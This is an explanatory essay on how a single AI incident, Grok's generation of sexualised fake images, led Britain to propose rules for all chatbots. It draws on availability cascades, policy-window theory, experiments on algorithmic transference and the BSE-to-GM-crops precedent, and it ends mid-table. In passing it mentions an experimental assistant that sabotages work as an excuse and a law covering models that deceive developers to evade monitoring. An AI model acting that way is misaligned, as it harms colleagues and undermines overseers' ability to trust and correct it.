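# How one prominent AI accident leads to rules for unrelated systems

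## What it means for one accident to shape rules for other systems

Governments write much of their safety law after something has gone wrong, and the law often applies to products that weren't involved. For example, in January 2026, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026), Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X because people were using Grok, the chatbot X hosts, to make and share sexualised fake pictures of women and children. X announced new restrictions on Grok. On 16 February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would make the providers of all AI chatbots, not only Grok's, answerable for illegal content under the Online Safety Act.

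Spillover happens when one system's failure leads to rules that also apply to different systems. The trigger system is the one whose failure started the demand for rules, in this case Grok. "Failure" here includes harm that users asked for. A covered system is any system the resulting rule applies to, so a homework tutor that runs on a language model would become one if the government does everything Starmer announced. A shared cause is a flaw that led to the accident and is also present in another system. Most disagreements about spillover are about shared causes. For example, a chatbot that cannot make pictures cannot produce the kind that led to the demand for rules, though it may have other problems.

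An accident can lead to broad rules in at least three ways, which usually operate together. The public and officials generalise from the failure to a whole class of systems. Advocates link the accident to proposals they already had. Drafters write the law in terms that cover more than the system that failed.

### From one failure to a general fear

The UK prime minister, Starmer, said the government had won its battle over Grok but "we've got to do it with all AI bots" (Daily Sabah, *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry*). *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, by the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein (1999), gives the best-known account of why people so easily generalise from one case. It starts from availability, the tendency to judge a danger as likelier when an example comes easily to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had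 described. Kuran and Sunstein concede that someone with little time and no data may do best by relying on the incidents they remember. But people remember the crash and forget the thousand uneventful trips. The tendency to generalise may be stronger with algorithms, because experimenters have found that people generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than a person's failure to other people, an effect they call algorithmic transference.

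An availability cascade begins when many people rely on this shortcut while listening to one another. Someone voices a fear after a striking event. Listeners who know little about the matter take the speaker's belief as evidence and adopt it, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others have doubts but keep quiet or nod along to avoid social disapproval, which is a reputational cascade. In both cases, the next person hears one more voice and has one more example to recall, so the danger seems likelier and more people speak up, even without a second accident. Some people set out to start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and include both companies that publicise enormous damages awards and environmental groups that publicise Three Mile Island.

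Their longest example is Love Canal, near Niagara Falls in New York State. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned waterway, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. Houses and a school went up there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and by the summer of 1978 resident Lois Gibbs, alarmed by stories in the local newspaper, was going door to door with a petition. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated had little influence. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that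 month, though other scientists later discredited the study. In polls, 80 percent of Americans said they wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps in general. Congress passed the Superfund law before the end of the year, with $1.6 billion to spend on such sites nationwide over five years. By 1994 the sum had reached $13.6 billion.

Kuran and Sunstein count this as a costly error because later health studies found no abnormal trends among the residents. But even if Love Canal was harmless, a dump in another state might not have been, and a false alarm could still lead to a law that other places needed. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their cases to illustrate harm, and they say that availability campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. Love Canal does clearly show the jump in scope, from one canal to every abandoned waste site in the United States, with very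 little argument about whether the sites resembled one another.

Sunstein (2005) added in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution creates hazards of its own, so nobody can be cautious about everything. People often choose which risks to guard against by how easily examples come to mind, whatever the risks' real size. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that risk rules also endorse one contested cultural vision or another. That seems right about Grok. Many people who wanted action had surely made no estimate of how often chatbots produce sexualised pictures of children. They found it intolerable that a company offered a product that did so at all, and better statistics would not have changed their minds. A demand for a wide rule is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that somebody has misjudged a probability.

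### Proposals that were waiting for an accident

Love Canal got the Superfund law passed, but the US Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting an ambitious law about contaminated sites before the headlines of 1978, as Kuran and Sunstein report.

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory about cases like this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, recently summarized it. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run more or less separately. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and worked-out solutions developed by people inside and outside government. The political stream contains conditions such as the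 national mood. Now and then a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people called policy entrepreneurs can join the three. They have put time, energy and resources into a proposal, and they argue that it solves the current problem.

An accident can lead to rules for other systems when the remedy was written before the accident happened. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", in a line that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes. Attention often moves on before anyone can work out a feasible solution from scratch, so a finished proposal has a large advantage over one designed to fit the accident. The finished proposal's scope, however, was chosen to address an earlier worry. This kind of spillover can happen without anybody misjudging a risk.

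Something similar happened in Britain. In its February announcement, published as the press release *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, the government went well beyond chatbots. It promised powers to act quickly on a minimum age for social media and on infinite scrolling, and a consultation that would look at children's use of VPNs (services that disguise where a user is). These may be excellent ideas, but they have little to do with a chatbot that makes sexualised pictures on request. Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, welcomed the announcement and said much of it mirrored what the charity had been pressing for, including enforcement of age limits and an end to addictive design.

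A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined it more strictly so that researchers could study such events systematically. Under Birkland's definition, the event must be rare and harmful, strike a particular place or community, and become known to the public and the policy elite at the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) uses natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples, and finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda and that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue afterwards.

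Birkland's early work also assumed that events help people learn what the real problem is. Two decades later, in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called that theory incomplete at best. Large events become symbols, and people in a debate can give them whatever meaning suits their goals. Some will argue that the accident would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the government had adopted their policy. Their opponents stall so that the debate moves from alarm to costs. The policy that wins may have little to do with the cause of the accident.

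An accident may also lead to no policy at all. The newsletter The Option Space compared disasters by whether they led to international agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to large reforms inside the United States but no treaty. Chernobyl in 1986 sent fallout across borders, and states adopted two binding conventions within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them. Fukushima in 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. These few cases cannot prove much, but they count against the idea that bigger disasters reliably lead to bigger rules. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Simon MacDougall, a strategist at the data company ZoomInfo, made the same observation on a conference panel about AI regulation, saying that timing, public pressure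 and media reaction also matter.

This had happened in AI policy before Grok. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote that high-profile incidents of discrimination, opacity and surveillance had driven policy shifts. Their examples include the pushback against algorithms in Britain's visa selection, an act on AI in video job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. They don't trace how each came about, so the list shows that the pattern was familiar by 2021 but not how strong it was.

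### The wording of scope

A scope definition is the wording in a law that determines which systems it covers. That wording can make a rule broader, or leave an odd gap in it, even when nobody acted out of fear or opportunism.

The Online Safety Act had such a gap. It regulates search services and "user-to-user services", such as social networks. A standalone chatbot does not fit neatly into either category, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet, but not one that composes its own answers and gives users no way to share them. Two chatbots with the same faults could have different legal duties because only one let users share its answers. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over Grok's pictures but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way,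 according to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close the gap. On 8 December, within a year of the trouble with one image-generating chatbot, they opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it. They are now considering whether to cover image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. A provider in scope will have to assess the risk that its service produces illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom can fine companies that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

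Lawmakers have legitimate reasons to draft rules broadly. Starmer's was that technology moves so quickly that legislation struggles to keep up, DW reported. Companies can also redesign a product to fall just outside a narrow definition. But drafters responding to the same accident could still define the covered systems by technology (all chatbots), by function (anything that alters a photograph of a real person) or by harm (anything that can produce illegal content), and these definitions would cover very different products.

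*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how several laws define the AI incidents that must be reported. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable "frontier" models, also counts certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The same episode could therefore be reportable in California but not in Europe. New York at first tied its definition to much larger harms (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage), then adopted California's instead. A legislature that borrows a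 definition also adopts someone else's judgement about which dangers belong together.

### How far one failure should move anyone

Broad rules can be a reasonable response to one accident, because a failure in one system is sometimes evidence about the others. A short calculation with Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a whole class of systems has a common flaw. If the flaw exists, each system has a 0.10 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If it does not, the chance is 0.01. Before any accident, the chance that a particular system fails is

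0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Then one system fails. The probability that the common flaw exists becomes

(0.2 × 0.10) / 0.028 = 0.71,

and the chance that a second system fails becomes

0.71 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.01 = 0.074, or 7.4%.

After the accident, a sensible person should think the second system more than two and a half times as likely to fail as before, even though nothing about that system has changed. A regulator who ordered an inspection of the whole class of systems would be learning from the accident in the ordinary way.

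If the systems share nothing relevant, the second system's figure should stay at 2.8%, however terrible the accident was. People may learn from the accident's severity how bad another failure would be, which is a good reason to care more about it, but that severity does not make a failure more likely in a system with a different design.

The same numbers give some idea of how availability affects the reasoning. The table assumes that the systems fail independently of one another once we know whether the common flaw exists.

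| What an observer takes into account | Probability of a common flaw | Chance that another system fails |
|---|---|---|
| No accident yet | 20% | 2.8% |
| One failure | 71% | 7.4% |
| One failure, mistakenly counted as two | 96% | 9.7% |
| One failure, and 10 other systems that ran all year without one | 49% | 5.4% |
| One failure, and 30 other systems that ran all year without one | 13% | 2.1% |

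A person who hears about one accident from two sources and counts the second report as new evidence becomes nearly certain of a flaw that the evidence makes only probable. In an availability cascade, a whole population makes roughly this mistake. Forgetting the systems that had no accident is an even larger mistake. With thirty of them in the record, the observer should end up slightly less worried about the next system than before the accident, because if the whole class shared the flaw, it would probably have had more than one failure.

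These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the prior probability of a common flaw had been 0.02, one failure would have raised it only to 17%. Nobody has a well-founded prior for "a flaw common to all chatbots", so people who start from different priors can reasonably disagree after an accident. They can also disagree about which class of systems the accident is evidence about. Grok is a chatbot, an image generator and a product that one company chose to release with weak restrictions, and its failure is better evidence about some of these classes than others. Defining a rule's scope means choosing one class, often before anyone has established where the flaw lay.

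### Four questions to ask of any case

The calculation cannot be run on most real accidents, for want of numbers. Four plainer questions do much of the same work:

1. Would the rule have covered the trigger system?
2. Would it have changed the outcome?
3. What else does it cover?
4. Do those other systems share the cause?

The first question is worth asking because advocates can use an accident to promote a proposal that would not have covered the system that failed. The second tests the claim that Birkland describes, that the right policy would have prevented the harm. A rule that would not have prevented it may still be good, since an accident can prompt a good law that has little to do with it, though legal scholars dispute how often lawmaking in a crisis turns out that way. But such a rule needs some justification other than the accident. The third question is about the text of the law.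 The fourth is usually the hardest to answer because it is about engineering and how companies behave.

The extended duties would have covered Grok's standalone service, which the Act largely missed, and might well have made a difference there. It is doubtful that they would have changed what happened on X, where people shared the pictures even though the Act already applied. The government has yet to decide what else the rule will cover, and the list in its consultation is long. Another image generator that accepts a photograph of a stranger and a request to sexualise it could clearly share the cause of the Grok accident, but a chatbot that only writes text does not. The government's case for covering text chatbots rests on a different danger, that they might encourage a user towards suicide, and Grok's pictures are not evidence for or against that.

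## Experiments on how people judge all AI after one system fails

In 2016 an algorithm used by the state of Arkansas cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, without explanation. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, showed a news story about the case to 205 Americans online. About half read the true version, and the rest read the same story with a person in place of the algorithm. The first group then rated how likely a different algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a different person there, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

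Longoni and colleagues, who are marketing researchers, named this gap algorithmic transference. It differs from the better-known algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in 2015. In algorithm aversion, people who see an algorithm and a person each make mistakes lose faith in that algorithm faster. Transference matters more for spillover because it concerns systems that have not failed.

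### Why people expect the next algorithm to fail

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in all, and preregistered them, which means that they put their plans on record before collecting data. These are the ratings from the first five sets:

| Study | Participants | What went wrong | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 205 online workers | Care hours | 5.32 | 4.84 |
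| 1b | 300, representative of the US population | Social security payments | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c | 202 with technology jobs or training | Fraud accusations | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| 3, no added information | 403 online workers (both versions) | Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| 3, told that the group varies widely | | Unemployment benefits | 4.64 | 4.45 |
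| 4 | 400 online workers | Social security payments | 4.69 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 304 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.39 | 4.60 |

The technology workers in Study 1c generalised about as much as everyone else, so expert advice may not correct the tendency. In Study 2, participants also took a 16-question quiz on AI, and their scores made no difference to the gap.

Study 2 tested whether the gap arises because people see algorithms as more alike than they see people. Participants rated how far they agreed that algorithms, or people, doing this sort of work in different states resemble one another. Agreement averaged 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, and in the statistical analysis this perceived likeness accounted for most of the gap. However, participants answered these questions after rating the second system, so someone who had just predicted that Arkansas's algorithm would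 fail like Michigan's might well have called the two alike to be consistent.

Study 3 deals with that problem by changing what people believed. Some participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms "share very few similarities". The rating for the second algorithm dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rating for a person. Longoni and colleagues argue that a general dislike of algorithms would have survived this information, so dislike cannot be the explanation. That seems right, though the researchers came close to telling participants what to answer. The result also makes the public look more reasonable than the word "overgeneralize" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Participants worried less about the second system after learning that it had little in common with the first, as they should under the probability benchmark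 in the previous section.

In Study 4, the effect was reliable only among people who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 on a scale of discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.4.

In Study 5, a third group rated an algorithm that would make a first calculation and leave the final decision to a person. Their average rating was 4.30, a little below the rating for a person working alone. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates transference, but participants in that group were largely rating a person. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 219 people judged an expert who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly. If that holds outside the laboratory, an accident with a human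 supervisor present may lead to demands about supervisors but not about other AI systems.

In three more of Longoni's studies, participants read about a failure elsewhere and then said whether they would apply to their own state for help if they needed it. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, disability benefits scored 3.15 when an algorithm would calculate them and 2.63 when a person would. Among parents asked about cash assistance for families, the figures were 3.97 and 2.93. Consumer protection services showed a similar gap. If people behave as they said they would, some could miss out on money they need because they generalised from another state's software failure.

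In a further study, participants expected another algorithm to repeat a failure (5.14) more than they expected another brand to repeat one (4.21). So it may matter a good deal whether the press describes an accident as a failure of the company or of AI.

None of these studies had a group that rated the second system without first reading about a failure. Some of the difference between 5.32 and 4.84 could therefore come from an existing opinion among participants that algorithms are worse than people at deciding who gets care. Studies 2 and 3 gave everyone the same background error rate, 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations, but that figure covered the whole programme and did not separate errors by algorithms from errors by people.

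### When an AI misbehaves

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, included a comparison group. They studied moral spillover, in which a judgement about one individual's conduct carries over to the group. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble for the resulting delays. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to do bad and good things, and how much moral concern they deserved.

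Participants judged assistants as a group more harshly after one of them did wrong, whether the assistants were chatbots or people. Misconduct by one chatbot raised the rating of how ready chatbot assistants are to do wrong from 2.74 to 3.93 on a 7-point scale. Misconduct by one human raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The effects for chatbots and humans did not differ significantly on this measure or on the other two.

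In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the results for AIs and humans differed. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating of all AIs' readiness to do wrong from 2.51 to 3.61, but when Ezal was human, the rating of all humans barely changed (4.05 to 4.15). The AI's misconduct also lowered ratings of all AIs' capacity for good and of the moral concern they deserve, while the same ratings of humans did not change significantly.

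Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as all much the same. They also suggest that people have too little experience of AI to hold settled views about it, which could explain most of the difference without any double standard. Suppose someone has known 1,000 people, of whom 100 behaved badly, and has heard of 10 AI systems, of which one did. One more bad person raises the first share from 10% to 10.1%, and one more bad AI raises the second from 10% to 18%, even though cases are counted the same way for both groups. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less inclined to wrongdoing than humans.

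The two experiments also differ in at least three ways: the name, the breadth of the group, and whether participants had to think about both humans and AIs. We can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered. The breadth of the group seems most likely, since "all humans" is a far bigger and more varied category than "personal assistants".

### Mistakes that no person would make

Some failures damage confidence more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI by a rule that works well for judging other people. Strong and weak students may both miss a hard question, so an examiner learns little from a miss, but strong students rarely miss an easy one. In an invented example, if weak students miss a hard question 90% of the time and strong students 60%, a miss multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 1.5. If the rates for an easy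 question are 20% and 2%, a miss multiplies those odds by 10.

The rule misleads when the problems that are easy for people are not the ones that are easy for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now long out of date. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans, but participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest and 65% of the hardest. When they saw it fail a problem, their confidence that it could solve another fell further if the failed problem was easy for humans. The slope that Dreyfuss and Raux estimate implies that failing one of their easy problems lowered confidence by about five percentage points more than failing one of their hard ones.

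They then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They give the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, and so is one about brands of baby food, but only the second seems absurd. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real wrong answers of one type or the other, which other parents had rated as equally useless. Of those who saw the more reasonable errors, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger errors.

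These experiments test what people infer about a system from one of its own failures, not what they infer about other systems. Those inferences could still contribute to spillover, because an absurd mistake probably makes a better news story than a reasonable one. Someone who reads the story might conclude that the system is incompetent, and then that similar systems are too.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find that failures on easy tasks make people less willing to use a tool than failures on hard tasks do. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Each participant received the same sum of money and could bid some of it to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if the tool succeeded.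 The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on easy diagrams did have a slightly larger effect on answers to a survey question about expected performance, and on bids after five failures among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

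The results here may differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's because participants also saw the successes and a summary of the error rate. People who hear about AI failures from the news get neither.

### Replications and contrary results

At least one later set of experiments supports the basic finding. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI errors with human errors in four settings and found that people generalised the AI errors more broadly. It attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors, whereas Longoni attributed it to perceived likeness. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) had already found, in seven preregistered studies, that the same belief makes people reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, and that pointing out the algorithm's ability to learn reduces this reluctance. The two explanations are compatible, but they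 suggest different remedies. A developer that publicly fixes a fault may reassure people who think AI cannot learn about its other products, but people who think all AI is alike need to hear how those products differ.

One algorithm's poor performance may also put people off unrelated algorithms. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes an experiment designed to test this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews the work and reports that the experiment found this effect.

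Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Someone who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with only 3 to 4 points more. Within each task, people revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Such slow revision is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public panics at the first error, but the participants saw routine results one at a time, not an accident that hurt someone.

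The evidence for algorithm aversion is more mixed. The two experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that it disappears when the AI's error is smaller or the human's is larger. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign of it when people evaluated answers to economics questions. Qin, Zhou and Zhong, in *Why human mistakes hurt more*, found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was severe or minor. This last result is compatible with transference, because people can be angrier about a human's error than an AI's and still expect other AI systems to fail.

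### From ratings to rules

None of these studies measured legislation, and neither Longoni's nor Manoli's asked participants whether they wanted a new rule. Participants' ratings are only distantly connected to lawmaking, for several reasons.

The effects are modest. In Study 1a, if one reader of each version were picked at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A small bias could grow in an availability cascade, in which people treat one another's worry as evidence, but these experiments questioned people individually and can't show whether it does. They also measured opinions within minutes of the story, whereas most legislation takes months.

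Algorithmic transference also does not quite measure what matters for law, which is how much an accident raises worry about other AI systems. It compares worry about algorithms with worry about people, but a legislature responding to an accident is not choosing between the two. Manoli's first experiment measures something close to the relevant quantity, and in it the rise for human assistants was about two thirds of the rise for chatbots. This suggests that people generalise about AI mostly as they would about any group, but somewhat more strongly.

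Longoni's participants generalized between algorithms that do the same job, from one state's benefits calculator to another's. Britain extended its rules from Grok to all chatbots, a much wider range of products. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which people who saw a language model's results in mathematics drew conclusions about its ability in physics but not about its grasp of literature. If people are that selective about a single model, they may be selective about different products too. Manoli asked about the broadest category anyone tested, "AIs, in general," but the questions were about moral character, and a person can think worse of AI's character without wanting a law on spam filters.

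The experiments suggest that a politician who proposes rules for all AI after one failure will probably find an audience that already partly believes the systems are alike. But the experiments give no reason to think that such an audience is enough to pass a law.

### When AI systems really are alike

Longoni and colleagues think government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies either build their own or hire different contractors. They did not check this for the systems in their stories, and systems from different suppliers can still share faults. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research led by computer scientist Rishi Bommasani on how deployed models, in areas such as computer vision and speech recognition, affect people who encounter many of them. By studying the models together, the researchers found patterns of systemic failure,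 in which different models fail the same people. Studying one model at a time would miss these patterns.

Treating products as alike is most justified when they run on the same underlying model. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one company's app, it may well give the same advice in another's. Faults can also pass between models. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports on research by Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI, which found that a language model can acquire traits from another through training data that seems unrelated to those traits.

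But products built on the same model don't share every failure. One company may have added a filter that another left out, or connected the model to a payment system when the other only lets it write text. A fault in the model is evidence about every product built on it, while a missing filter is evidence about companies that leave filters out, including those that use a different model. Participants in Study 2 were in effect asked the right question, whether the systems share underlying characteristics, but they had no way to find out.

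Longoni and colleagues suggest that transference also occurs in business, and give the example of Best Buy, an American electronics chain. Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, a firm whose algorithm scored shoppers and wrongly barred many of them from returning goods. Customers brought a class action against Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refunds. If those companies had bought their scores from the same firm, the customers were not overgeneralising.

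## Mad cow disease and Europe's rules for genetically modified crops

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British government vets identified in 1986. Most scientists think it is caused by a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold too. Cattle caught it from feed containing meat and bone meal, which rendering plants made from slaughterhouse waste, including the brains and spinal cords of infected cows. Rendering did not destroy the prions. An infected cow usually took about five years to fall ill, so the disease had been spreading this way for a long time before anyone noticed. More than 180,000 British cattle eventually developed it.

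The government banned such feed for cattle in 1988, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest offal from human food. It also kept telling people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of press cameras. In 1994 the Welsh secretary, John Redwood, told Parliament that anyone could safely eat beef, including hospital patients.

On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons about ten cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease, in people under 42. The government's scientific advisers still had no proof that people could catch BSE (mad cow disease) from beef, but they now thought exposure to BSE before the offal ban was the most likely explanation for the cases (Hansard, 1996). Dorrell added that the risk from eating beef was probably extremely small by then. Harriet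 Harman replied for the opposition that public confidence was "hanging by a thread". The new disease, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in Britain.

Another MP, Glenda Jackson, asked Dorrell whether the earlier advice had ruled out any danger to people. Dorrell said it had not. He said the advisers had only ever reported that there was no evidence of a link, and the government had introduced its controls in case there was one. That may have been fair to the advisers, but ministers had been making the much stronger claim that anyone could safely eat beef.

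A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips later concluded that the government had not lied (BSE Inquiry, 2000). It found that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, so they told neither the public nor the people enforcing the precautions that there might be a risk. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and reported that the public felt betrayed when the announcement came.

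Over the next eight years the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops and then adopted some of the strictest rules for them in the world. Many accounts attribute those rules partly to BSE. If they are right, a crisis over what farmers fed to cows helped bring about strict rules for an unrelated practice, the genetic modification of plants.

### What the crops shared with the cattle feed

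A transgenic crop carries a gene that engineers took from another organism. The modified soya that reached Europe in 1996 had a bacterial gene that let it survive a weedkiller, and the modified maize had one that made it poisonous to certain insects. Neither crop contains prions or depends on feeding animals to their own kind. Such crops could have their own dangers, such as a new allergen or genes that spread to wild relatives, but BSE is not evidence about them. Soya can even replace meat and bone meal as a source of protein in animal feed.

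A law on genetically modified crops would not have covered the feed that caused the epidemic, so it would not have prevented any cases. Mad cow disease and the possible risks of modified crops had no biological cause in common.

### From the first shipments to the laws of 2003

The timing was very bad for modified crops, as American farmers harvested their first modified soya in 1996, a few months after Dorrell's statement. It made up about 2 percent of the American soya crop and arrived in Europe mixed with the rest. The EU had already approved it for import, but European retailers demanded that exporters keep it separate, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes (Vogel and Lynch, 2001, *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*). In December the European Commission approved a modified maize over the objections of several governments, and the following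 April the European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend the decision.

The first rules were about labelling. A 1997 regulation required labels on new foods that differed from existing ones, and later measures extended this to the modified soya and maize already on sale. By January 2000, any food with at least 1 percent modified material needed a label. Very few products carried one, because almost all shops refused to stock labelled food.

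Meanwhile, the EU approved no new modified crop between 1998 and May 2004. On 24 June 1999 its environment ministers indicated support for a moratorium. Five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) went further and said they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability.

The rules those governments wanted came in stages. Directive 2001/18 replaced the existing law on releasing modified organisms into the environment, limited each consent to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after sale. Under two regulations of 2003, a company must get modified food or feed authorised, and everyone in the supply chain must pass on records of where it came from. The regulations also lowered the threshold for labels to 0.9 percent. Oil pressed from modified soya needs a label even if no laboratory could tell it from ordinary oil,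 but milk from a cow that ate the soya does not.

Between these laws, in January 2002, the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority. It assesses risks, while politicians and the Commission decide what to do about them. Its creation is directly linked to BSE. Vogel and Lynch trace the decision, made at a summit in December 2000, to the failure over beef.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt in approvals at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had operated an undeclared general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 that caused "undue delay". It also faulted six member states for bans on EU-approved products that were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified foods were safe, or object to the EU requiring approval for them. Approvals had already resumed by then.

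### How much of this BSE caused

Europe had a law on genetically modified organisms before the scandal. The Commission proposed it in 1988, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), and governments adopted it in 1990, six years before Dorrell's statement. It was strict from the start. A company had to submit an environmental risk assessment before a field trial and apply again before selling anything, and any member state with good reason to think an approved product dangerous could provisionally ban it.

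The 1990 law also settled the scope of regulation. Officials in Brussels had disagreed about whether to regulate how breeders make a plant or the plant itself. The environment department wanted to regulate the process, and it won over the research department's objections. American officials had the same argument in the 1980s and chose to regulate the product, so a modified tomato there had to meet much the same standard as any other tomato. BSE therefore can't explain why European law singles out genetic modification.

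The quarrels over approvals also began before 1996. In 1994 a British company applied to sell a modified oilseed rape. Denmark and Austria opposed it, citing their own research that showed it contaminating local crops. The application won a sufficient majority in February 1995, but arguments about labelling delayed it until mid-1997.

Europe's strict system had still approved modified crops, but then it stopped, and Britain and France in particular turned against the crops. Both changes need explaining. British advisers had recommended approving the oilseed rape, and France was so favourable that in June 1997, according to Vogel and Lynch, it was the only country to vote for allowing farmers to grow modified maize.

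Their claim that it is "impossible to exaggerate" the effect of BSE on how Europeans saw modified food is too strong, as some of the survey figures in their own paper suggest. The table gives the share of people who called genetic engineering a serious health hazard in 1995 or, a few years later, called genetic modification a serious risk in food.

| Country | 1995 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
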